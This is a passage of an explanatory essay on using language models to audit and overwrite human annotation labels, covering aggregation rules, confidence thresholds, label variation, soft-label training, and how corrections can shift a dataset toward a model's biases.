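# Using language models to correct human labels in training data, and the risk of imposing the model's own biases

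## How a language model audits a labelled dataset

Researchers train and test many machine-learning systems on examples labelled by people, called annotators. An annotator might decide whether a comment is offensive or whether a summary is faithful to its source. Annotators make mistakes, and dataset builders now use large language models (LLMs) to look for them. In an LLM audit, the model labels each item afresh, a script compares the new labels with the existing ones, and the builders check, delete or overwrite the existing labels that differ. These audits do find real mistakes. But some questions have several defensible answers, and on those questions a disagreement between the model and the annotator is not evidence that the annotator made a mistake. If the builders overwrite the label anyway, they replace a valid human judgement with the model's output, and the corrected file may not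 show the change.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with invented comments that two annotators each judge twice. One annotator labels "You're being ridiculous." offensive both times and the other labels it inoffensive both times, because their thresholds differ. They share a standard under which "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." is not offensive, but one of them labels it offensive by mistake the first time and inoffensive the second.

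Suppose a dataset labels both comments "offensive", and a language model assigns "not offensive" a probability of 0.96 for each. An audit that flags any label the model contradicts with a probability above 0.95 will flag both, and its output will look the same for each. Overwriting the labels would correct an error on the "dumbest" comment but erase a careful annotator's judgement on the "ridiculous" one.

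### From several annotators to one gold label

Annotation projects usually collect several labels per item and reduce them to one, the gold label, which later users treat as correct. The gold label can depend on the rule used to combine the answers. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, hired three crowd workers per item to judge whether a generated text was consistent with its source. They aggregated the answers both by majority and by a strict rule that labelled an item "inconsistent" if any worker did. An item with two votes for "consistent" and one against gets opposite gold labels under the two rules.

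A dataset also needs a rule for ties between annotators. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic. Most of the comments have four raters, so one that splits them two against two gets the same gold label as one that all four call toxic. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators voted on whether each part of an argument was a claim, a premise or neither. They were unanimous on 29.3% of the parts, a majority decided 68.1%, and an adjudicator settled the remaining ties. Most of the gold labels therefore had at least one dissenter. The project released all the original votes, so later users can see which labels were disputed.

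Experts more often settle disagreements by talking. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how language-processing papers describe their annotators. Two people labelled each annotation task independently, discussed their differences, and called in a third person when they could not agree. The researchers found released guidelines for only 34.1% of 2,667 annotation tasks. Whoever writes the prompt for an auditing model may therefore not have the definitions that the annotators worked from, and the model and the annotators can then disagree because they were answering different questions.

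*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption behind gold labels that every item has a single true label. An audit that compares one model label with one gold label relies on the same assumption.

Builders still have good reason to remove errors. Wrong labels in training data obscure the pattern a model should learn, and those in test data cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) corrected two test collections for translating English sentences into formal logic, then retested three language models. On FOLIO, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and its lead over the runner-up, GPT-4o-mini, grew from 2.5 percentage points to 12.7. Some of the gain may have come from the corrected vocabulary of logical symbols that the models also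 received for the second test, rather than from better gold labels.

### The audit, step by step

Nahum and colleagues describe the procedure most clearly. They gave each item to four language models, each with four differently worded prompts, and asked for a 1 if the item was consistent or a 0 if it was inconsistent. They gave the models no worked examples. A language model produces a probability for every next piece of text (a token), so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "1" and "0", rescale them to sum to one, and average them over all models and prompts. They took the label with the higher average as the audit's label, and that average as its confidence.

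The audit then flags each item where the model's label differs from the original and the model's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. If four runs gave "consistent" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.70, the average would be 0.91, and the item would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.95. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, Nahum and colleagues also required a gap of more than one point, so a 3 against a 4 did not count as a disagreement.

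One of the flagged items was a clear labelling error that the method caught. The source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated sentence read "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed.

Other audits show the model the existing answer and ask whether it is correct. Brunello and colleagues allowed three responses: yes, no, and a question mark for cases where the model is uncertain or the sentence has several defensible translations. They added the question mark because a choice between yes and no would force the model either to reject legitimate readings or to pick one as the correct reading. This is an improvement, but the question mark does not distinguish an ambiguous sentence from an unsure model.

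#### Where the confidence score comes from

Some language model providers do not release token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes two substitutes. An auditor can ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives each label, or can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Both methods give coarse scores. With four repetitions of a two-way question, the winning label's share can only be 50%, 75% or 100%, so any threshold above 75% requires unanimity. For stated confidence, the paper found that Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values across a whole dataset of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. The paper studied classification in general, not audits, but an auditor who moved a threshold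 from just below 95% to just above it could drastically change the number of flagged labels.

A high score measures how strongly the model favours its own label, and a model can consistently favour a wrong one. Yue and Vance compared LLM labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd labelled non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. If Haiku audited these crowd labels without a score threshold, it would dispute the label of every comment it flagged. Averaging over several models may not remove this bias, because averaging cancels errors that differ between models, and all seven that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged comments containing "you".

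A model's disagreements with human labels can also be mostly in one direction on hate speech. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini disagreed with 1,066 human labels (13.6% of the total), and in 748 of those cases it labelled as "hate" what people had labelled "non-hate".

#### Review, filter or flip

After the model flags a label, the builders decide whether to send it to a person for review, drop the item (filtering), or replace the label with the model's (flipping). Brunello and colleagues use the verdicts only to order the queue for human reviewers, with malformed outputs first, then question marks, then noes, and yeses last.

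Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, built a safety filter for companies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel their training and test data, which covered toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a model through its prompt. Gemini changed the labels of 20.9% of the 48,218 text items, 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and 341 from "passed" to "failed". The labels of the synthetic audio clips generated from these texts changed too. *Protect* describes the main effect as correcting false positives. That may well be right for labels based on keywords, which the team's own manual checks had found to be common. But people examined only samples of the changes, and some of the 9,738 original labels could be judgements about toxicity or sexism that an annotator would defend. We can't tell how many from the published counts.

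Developers run similar audits on preference data, which they use to train language models. Each record shows which of two model responses a person preferred. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score both responses and treated a label as wrong whenever the rejected response scored higher. Flipping those labels lowered the trained model's quality score on all four datasets, while removing the pairs raised it on three. For factual consistency, however, Nahum and colleagues found that flipping worked better than filtering at high confidence.

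Arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. If a share *q* of the flagged binary labels is wrong, flipping them all changes their error rate from *q* to 1 − *q*, which is an improvement only when *q* is above one half. This calculation assumes that each label is either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to the "ridiculous" comment.

Large datasets push builders towards automation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from 40 million preference pairs. The first stage covered about one million pairs. People verified some of the labels, and LLMs labelled the other pairs using those decisions as examples. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions and used no human annotation.

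### What earlier methods did differently

Automatic error detection is older than LLMs. The earlier methods train a classifier on the suspect dataset and look for items that it fits badly, either because the training loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) stays high or because the classifier gives the stored label a low probability. Confident learning is the best-known version. *LLM Evaluation*, a guide from the software company behind Label Studio, applies it to labels that came from a model. The user splits the data into ten parts, trains a classifier on nine and predicts the labels of the tenth, and repeats this until every item has a probability from a classifier that did not train on it. The method then flags items whose labels conflict with those probabilities as possible errors.

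The classifier learns its standard from the dataset's own labels, so it also learns any mistake that annotators make consistently. Results in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) are consistent with this. When random errors were added to about 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, an image collection, the estimated error rate was about 19%. The estimate was also about 19% for labels from human annotators, even though 41% of those labels were wrong. An LLM's standard comes from outside the dataset, so the LLM can catch a mistake that all the annotators share, but it can also dispute a convention that they all had reason to follow.

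### Error, variation and two kinds of damage

A label is an error if the annotator would withdraw it, or if no reasonable reading of the item and the instructions supports it. Label variation occurs when one item has different labels that are each defensible. Gruber and colleagues treat variation as signal and errors as noise, and stress that one dataset can contain both.

Chew and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. The label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

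μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, β*ⱼ*, ρ*ᵢ*, σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

where μ is the reading that people share, δ this annotator's stable departure from it, β the difficulty of the item, ρ the annotator's general tendencies (a habit of missing sarcasm, say), and σ the accidents of the moment. The disagreement over "ridiculous" sits in δ and the slip over "dumbest" in σ. Separating them takes labels from several annotators, preferably on more than one occasion, or a second conversation with the annotator. A file with one gold label per item offers neither. Later studies explain why disagreement is often worth keeping.

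A model that changes labels can damage a dataset in two ways. Label homogenisation is a fall in the variety of labels, across annotators or across the dataset. Bias amplification is an increase in a systematic skew after a step of correction or training. Suppose annotators mark 10% of one group's comments as toxic and 6% of everyone else's. If the model then flips some labels and the rates become 14% and 6%, the gap has doubled from four percentage points to eight. Homogenisation can happen without bias amplification, for instance when a model settles every split vote evenly in both directions.

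### Two measures: kappa and label entropy

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label. Raw percentages flatter it, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, subtracts that share:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each label 10 of 100 comments toxic, and they agree on 4 toxic and 84 non-toxic comments, *pₒ* is 0.88 and *pₑ* is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, which is low even though the annotators agree on 88% of the comments. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the same effect in categories where nearly every item had the same value.

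Kappa can also rise for reasons that have little to do with independent judgement. Nahum and colleagues asked two experts to settle disputed items. The experts' Fleiss's kappa was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

For a single item, the usual measure of disagreement is label entropy. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, divide it by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

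*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) / log *n*

where *p*(*x*) is the share of annotators who chose label *x* and *n* the number of labels. With two labels and four raters, a unanimous vote gives 0, a three-to-one vote gives 0.81 and an even split gives 1. An even split in Civil Comments thus has the highest possible entropy and still becomes a plain "toxic" in the gold column. High entropy can mean that an item is hard or that people legitimately differ over it, as Brown and colleagues point out, so the number alone does not identify errors. It is still useful for detecting homogenisation: if average entropy falls after a model joins the process, variety has gone down. Anyone who wants to check needs the individual votes from before and after.

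### Correction, pre-annotation and labelling from scratch

Studies of LLMs and labels test three procedures. One is automated correction, which starts from existing human labels and changes some of them, as Avinash and colleagues did. Only studies of this procedure show directly what the altered dataset looks like.

In pre-annotation, a person sees the model's suggested label before deciding. Experiments on pre-annotation measure how much people follow these suggestions. Reviewing flagged labels becomes pre-annotation if the reviewer can see the model's suggestion. Nahum and colleagues avoided this by hiding both the original label and the model's label from their experts.

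In labelling from scratch, the model receives unlabelled items. Researchers may then compare its labels with human ones, as Brown and colleagues did with three models, three prompts and about 75,000 labels. Such comparisons show where a model disagrees with people, and so which labels an audit is likely to dispute. They do not show how many of those disputes would clear a confidence threshold, or what a reviewer would do with them. Some projects combine the procedures. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), an LLM labels discussions on the software-hosting site GitHub from scratch, a second program estimates which of those labels are unreliable, and people make the final decision on those it flags. If the LLM makes a confident mistake and the second program misses it, the mistake stays in the data unreviewed.

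## Studies of why annotators disagree

Replacing the minority's labels would lose nothing of value if annotators disagreed only through carelessness. Researchers can check whether carelessness is the only cause by asking many people the same question. Careless answers scatter around one point, while two defensible readings produce two clusters that reappear when a different group answers.

### Two clusters of answers

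Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for such clusters in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". They removed 14 workers whose answers correlated unusually poorly with others' and 37 who had given too few usable answers. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

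For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, the shape expected if ratings reflect one true answer plus noise. The second could combine several bell curves. In 20% of the pairs, the second model gave more than a fifth of its weight to a second curve, and where the two models differed, the one with extra curves usually predicted the held-out ratings better. In one such pair, the disagreement was over whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs showed consensus around one answer, so a gold label is often a fair summary. Including the excluded workers did not change the conclusions.

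In an experiment they call exploratory, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They were testing whether people disagree because a lone sentence gives too little context, leaving each person to fill the gap differently. Using a separate set of examples, they showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could increase the variance, but tiredness should not create two clusters of ratings. The evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

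### What annotators believe, and who they are

Annotators' beliefs account for some of their disagreement about toxicity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questionnaires about their attitudes. For anti-Black posts, annotators who endorsed racist beliefs gave lower racism ratings (a correlation of −0.57), and those who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ones (0.53). More conservative annotators also gave lower ratings (−0.44). Race mattered less. Black annotators rated these posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

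The associations were much weaker for other kinds of text. For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was only 0.09, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly.

In a second study, which was closer to an ordinary annotation project, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (regression coefficient −0.19, not directly comparable with the correlations above). A project could therefore get different gold labels for the same posts if it recruited a different mix of annotators.

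Demographic categories alone explain less disagreement than one might expect. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 annotations by over 8,000 people, drawn from four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their regression models gave each annotator and each item a separate baseline, so that one unusually strict person would not look like a difference between groups. They counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. In two datasets, no annotator characteristic met this criterion by itself. Most of the effects that met it came from the wording, and some came from combinations of wording and annotator characteristics. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

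Maurer and colleagues also split one dataset's annotators at random into two halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the demographic effects appeared in both. Another apparent effect, in a different dataset, was an accident of sampling. Hindu annotators happened to receive more posts with slang and misspellings, and tended to rate those posts as not hateful. It would therefore be a mistake to defend or dismiss a label because of its annotator's group. The link between demographics and labels is weaker still for tasks such as sentiment and textual inference, where the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that demographics do not consistently explain differences.

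Individual annotators are more predictable than groups. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used a dataset in which four annotators labelled textual inferences and explained each label. Agreement between any two of them was modest, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the annotator from the label and explanation, after mathematically reducing the influence of the item's content. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may reflect writing style more than judgement, and four people are a small sample. An annotator can also be consistently wrong, for example after misunderstanding an instruction.

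### Human label variation and perspectivism

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" and listed causes including ambiguous items, unsure annotators, real disagreement, and multiple correct answers. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views cannot all hold. In one of the paper's examples, someone answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", which annotators could reasonably label as a yes or a no.

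Perspectivism means keeping and modelling annotators' differing judgements instead of reducing them to one label. In practice, this means dataset builders should release each annotator's labels. Plank urges them to do so even if they can only release them for a small part of the data. Plank also urges them to add documentation and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators.

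One argument for this is that anyone who has the votes can compute a majority label, but nobody can recover the votes from the label.

Majority voting also underrepresents minority views. Suppose one person in five would call a certain kind of comment offensive. With three randomly chosen annotators, the majority label will be "offensive" for about 10% of such comments. With five, the figure falls to about 6%. Adding annotators makes the minority view rarer among the gold labels, even though the individual votes give a more accurate estimate of how common it is.

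#### Disagreement in preference data

Annotators also disagree about which of two language model responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of such comparisons, containing 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. The length and detail of the responses played a part in 38% and 44% of the pairs sampled from the two datasets, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%.

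*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) draws a moral conclusion from findings like these. It is about post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model using human feedback. In their account, researchers first treated label variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that it should now be treated as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. On this view, preserving variation would be right even if it never improved a model's accuracy. The paper states a position and reports no new experiments, so it offers little to persuade a reader who rejects the moral premise.

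Their practical proposals are easier to accept. They say developers should recruit annotators as a survey would, with a defined population and quotas, and should publish each annotator's preferences. Where a system must give a single answer, it can still record dissent, as a court publishes a minority opinion alongside a binding ruling.

Xu and colleagues also cite *Diverging Preferences* for the claim that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the study's "errors" category covers faulty responses, such as hallucinations, and no category covers annotators' mistakes. If an annotator chose at random between a long and a short response, any resulting disagreement could easily be mistaken for one about length.

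### The case for one answer

Some disagreement has nothing to do with values or perspective. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists unclear guidelines, poorly defined labels, missing context and poor work by annotators among the known causes. A dataset that keeps every label also retains the errors these problems produce.

*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes disagreement among crowd workers on a textual inference task. The task involved complement coercion, which occurs in sentences such as "She began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. The researchers attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario and judged that only one label was typically correct. Training a model on the full range of labels would therefore have taught it the workers' mistakes.

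Some annotators change their labels when asked for their reasons. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, built a language model that questioned annotators about their choices without supplying an answer. They compared it with an earlier study in which annotators had debated each other. On a task with known answers, about how terms in a sentence relate, annotators changed their labels more often than those in the earlier study, and their accuracy after the discussion was higher (64.8% against 48.9%). The two methods did not differ on sarcasm, which has no agreed answers. The results fit the earlier study's distinction between resolvable and irresolvable disagreement.

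#### Recording views or applying a policy

Some projects need one consistent rule even though reasonable people differ. For example, a platform that removes hate speech under a published policy should reach the same decision whoever reviews the post. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes descriptive tasks, in which annotators record their own views, from prescriptive tasks, in which they apply one view set out in the guidelines.

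To illustrate the difference, the researchers divided 60 annotators into three equal groups and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Group | Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
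| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most informative for audits. Its members were asked a question that implied a correct answer, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their personal opinions. The short definition they were given evidently did not provide a shared standard. A dataset made this way neither deliberately surveys opinion nor consistently applies a policy, so an auditing model that "corrects" it has no agreed rule to apply.

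Disagreement also means different things in the two kinds of task. In a prescriptive project, it shows that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the project team should fix the problem. In a descriptive project, a low kappa may only mean that the question is subjective.

Prescriptive labelling requires somebody to choose the view that the guidelines impose, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the rule consistently, not that the rule is a good one. Descriptive projects must similarly choose whom to recruit, and a handful of annotators per item cannot represent a population.

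### Training on the full spread of labels

Models trained on the full spread of labels reproduce human disagreement better than models trained on majority labels. They are only sometimes more accurate.

A hard label is the majority's choice, and a soft label is the share of annotators who chose each option. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the hard label is "toxic" and the soft label is 60% toxic, 40% non-toxic. The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities *q* lie from the annotators' shares *p* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

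*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

For this comment, a model that predicts "toxic" with a probability of 0.60 scores 0, a perfect match, and one that predicts it with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.56. Both models have the same accuracy against the majority label because both favour "toxic".

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on hard and soft labels from three datasets, with ten runs of each.

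| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (textual inference) | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard (ambiguous photographs) | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The divergence fell significantly on all three datasets, but accuracy rose significantly only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32%, but the falls calculated from their figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

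This comparison also favours soft labels because training on them minimises the same divergence that the test measures. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) raises this objection about its own results on manuscript pages, where soft labels brought predictions closer to the spread of expert opinion without improving accuracy. As a control, the study used label smoothing, which blurs the hard labels without using any annotator's vote. Smoothing did not bring predictions closer to the spread of expert opinion, so the experts' votes must have carried information that blurring did not supply.

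*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tests whether correcting the labels alone would give the same benefit. The researchers collected new human labels for a set of ambiguous images and trained models first on the new majority labels and then on the full spread of labels. Accuracy was 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher with the full spread than with the majority labels. The benefit was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where people rarely disagree.

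Evidence from a more contentious task is weaker. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) classified the stance of news documents on controversial topics. Soft labels raised the accuracy of one model, RoBERTa, from 56.1% to 60.4%, but that is a difference of only six documents in a test set of 139. The researchers had also dropped every document without a majority label, which removed the most disputed cases.

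Training on individual annotators' votes does not help every kind of model. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score responses during post-training, on every annotator's preference. Standard reward models still scored one response much higher than the other when annotators had disagreed about which was better. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response improved at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

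A soft label, like label entropy, can be the same whether annotators are split into two firm camps or are all unsure. Systems in the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) therefore had one task of predicting the spread of labels for each item and another of predicting the label each annotator gave. The second task requires a dataset that links every label to an anonymous annotator number.

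Developers who have each annotator's labels may not need new training software to use them. They can draw one of these labels at random for each item on every pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this method has the same objective, on average, as training on soft labels.

### A test for a dissenting label

When a majority or a model contradicts an annotator, a reviewer can work through these questions in order.

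1. **Does a written rule settle the item?** In a prescriptive task with a clear rule, the label is valid only if it follows the rule, however sincerely the annotator disagrees. If the rule is silent or ambiguous, the builders should amend it and relabel every affected item, including those where annotators happened to agree.
2. **Did the annotator answer the question about the item?** A misread sentence, a missing piece of context or a wrong click makes the label an error.
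3. **Would the annotator give the same label again?** The reviewer should show the item and the instructions, but neither the majority's answer nor the model's, since either could sway the annotator.
4. **Does a reasonable reading of the item and the instructions support the label?** The reason need not persuade the reviewer. It has to fit the text and the definition of the label.

In a descriptive task, a label that passes the last three questions is valid even if nobody else chose it. Many reviewers will be unable to answer the first question because dataset builders often don't publish their guidelines. The annotator is often no longer available either. The reviewer can then look at a written explanation, the same person's labels on similar items, or whether other people independently chose the same label. Formal methods use this kind of evidence. *NUTMEG* (2025), for example, uses information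 about subgroups to separate systematic disagreement from noise. If the evidence is still inconclusive, it is safer to keep the label and mark it as disputed.

An annotator who endorses racist beliefs may rate an anti-Black post "not racist" and stand by it. That label accurately records an objectionable view in a survey of opinion, but it is an error in training data for a filter whose policy defines such posts as racist. Builders who do not want the view in their data can write a policy or recruit different annotators, and disclose that they did. If a dataset is meant to record annotators' opinions, overwriting the label and logging the change as a corrected mistake would misrepresent what the annotator thought.

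## When correction moves a dataset towards the model: the theory

An auditing model that labels every clear case correctly can still move a dataset towards its own biases. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments, each with one annotator's label. For 600 comments, only one label is reasonable, and the annotators got 30 of these wrong. The other 400 are contested, meaning a careful reader could defend either label. The annotators labelled 160 of them "offensive" (40%) and 240 "not offensive".

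The auditor is confident and right about all 600 clear comments. It is also confident about 200 of the contested ones, where the annotators' labels have the same 40/60 split, and it labels all 200 "not offensive". Its confidence on the remaining 200 is below the threshold, so the audit leaves their labels unchanged.

| | Clear (600) | Contested, auditor confident (200) | Contested, auditor unsure (200) |
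|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 570 right, 30 wrong | 80 offensive, 120 not | 80 offensive, 120 not |
| Flags | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| After flipping | 600 right | 0 offensive, 200 not | 80 offensive, 120 not |
| After filtering | 570 right | 0 offensive, 120 not | 80 offensive, 120 not |

The audit flags 110 labels, of which 30 (27%) are errors and 80 are valid judgements. Flipping all 110 fixes every error but cuts the share of "offensive" labels among the contested comments from 40% to 20%. Filtering instead deletes the 80 comments with valid labels, which leaves 80 "offensive" labels among the remaining 320 contested comments, or 25%. Label entropy, calculated over the contested comments as a group, falls from 0.97 to 0.72 after flipping and to 0.81 after filtering.

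"Not offensive" is a defensible label for each of the 80 comments, so an expert who checked the flipped dataset one label at a time would accept every new label. The expert would miss the loss, which shows up only in the totals.

Agreement with the auditor can't validate the correction either. Of the 800 labels on comments that the auditor judges confidently, it originally agreed with 690 (86%). Flipping the other 110 labels raises agreement to 100%, and so does removing them. A careful reviewer who corrected the 30 errors among those 110 and kept the 80 valid labels would produce a better dataset, but agreement would rise only to 90%, so a team that chose between datasets by agreement would reject it.

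### What determines the size of the shift

Four quantities determine how far flipping moves the labels:

- *c*, the share of all items that are contested (0.4 in the example)
- *g*, the share of contested items on which the auditor is confident (0.5)
- *a*, the annotators' rate of "offensive" labels on contested items (0.4)
- *s*, the auditor's rate of "offensive" labels on the contested items it is confident about (0)

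If the annotators' rate is the same whether or not the auditor is confident, flipping changes the share of "offensive" labels among contested items by

*g*(*s* − *a*)

and the share across the whole dataset by *c* times as much, leaving aside the corrected errors. In the example, the change is 0.5 × (0 − 0.4), or −20 percentage points, among contested comments and −8 points overall.

The difference *s* − *a* is the auditor's skew. An auditor without a skew doesn't change the totals, but it can still replace many people's judgements. Suppose the auditor labelled 40% of the 200 comments "offensive", as the annotators did, but its choices had no relation to theirs. The two would disagree on 96 comments, and flipping would overwrite all 96 labels without changing the 40/60 split. Anyone who later used the file to study individual annotators would find the auditor's labels on those comments instead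 of the annotators' own.

The share of flags that are real errors depends on the same quantities. If *e* is the share of all items with a wrong label that the auditor catches, and *d* is how often auditor and annotator differ on the contested items where the auditor is confident, that share is

*e* / (*e* + *cgd*)

which gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.08), or 27%. Now suppose that only 5% of the items are contested and everything else stays the same. The share rises to 75%. An auditor's good record on a factual dataset therefore says little about how it will do on an opinion dataset, even if its skill on clear items is identical.

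The confidence threshold gives builders direct control over only one of these quantities, *g*. Raising the threshold helps if the auditor's confidence is lower on contested items than on clear ones. If its confidence is the same on both, a higher threshold excludes real errors and valid judgements from correction at the same rate.

### Mistakes that the audit never flags

The example is optimistic because the auditor is right about every clear comment. Suppose instead that 10 of the 30 mislabelled comments are sarcastic, and that the auditor misses the sarcasm just as the annotators did. The audit now flags 20 errors instead of 30. Flipping the flagged labels still brings agreement to 100%, but the 10 shared mistakes stay in the dataset. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), on an industrial programme for labelling search data, notes that errors can escape detection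 when the model and the annotator are both wrong.

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem. Some researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one by retesting only the people on whom the two disagree, then revising the older test's results to match the retest. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against this method, called discrepant resolution, in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests.

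The guidance works through an example with 220 people. The two tests agree on 211 of them (95.9%), but both are wrong about seven of those 211. A perfect reference test, used only on the nine disagreements, shows that the new test was right in eight. Revising the results raises apparent agreement to 99.5% but leaves the seven shared errors in place. Agreement can only go up, because only the disagreements are retested. The FDA points out that agreement would rise even if a coin flip replaced the reference test. In this example, it would rise to about 98% on average.

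*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that applying a reference test only to cases where a new test and an existing one disagree biases the results, usually making the new test look better than it is. The FDA's remedy is to apply the reference test to at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. For an LLM audit, that means giving reviewers a random sample of unflagged labels as well as the flagged ones. The analogy is limited because a reference test can reveal whether a patient has a disease, but a contested comment has no true label to reveal.

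Selecting items by disagreement also complicates later evaluations of the auditing model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) built a test collection for inferring speakers' attributes from text, and oversampled items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. It then had people relabel those items and evaluated Claude on the result. The initial annotators did not see the model's outputs, people decided the final labels, and the evaluation included other models. Even so, *WhoSaidIt* acknowledges a possible circularity and attaches a caveat to Claude's scores.

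#### Why a second opinion may not help

An obvious precaution is to have another model check each disputed label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analysed what happens when the checkers share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. In their model, the probability that a checker approves the existing label is

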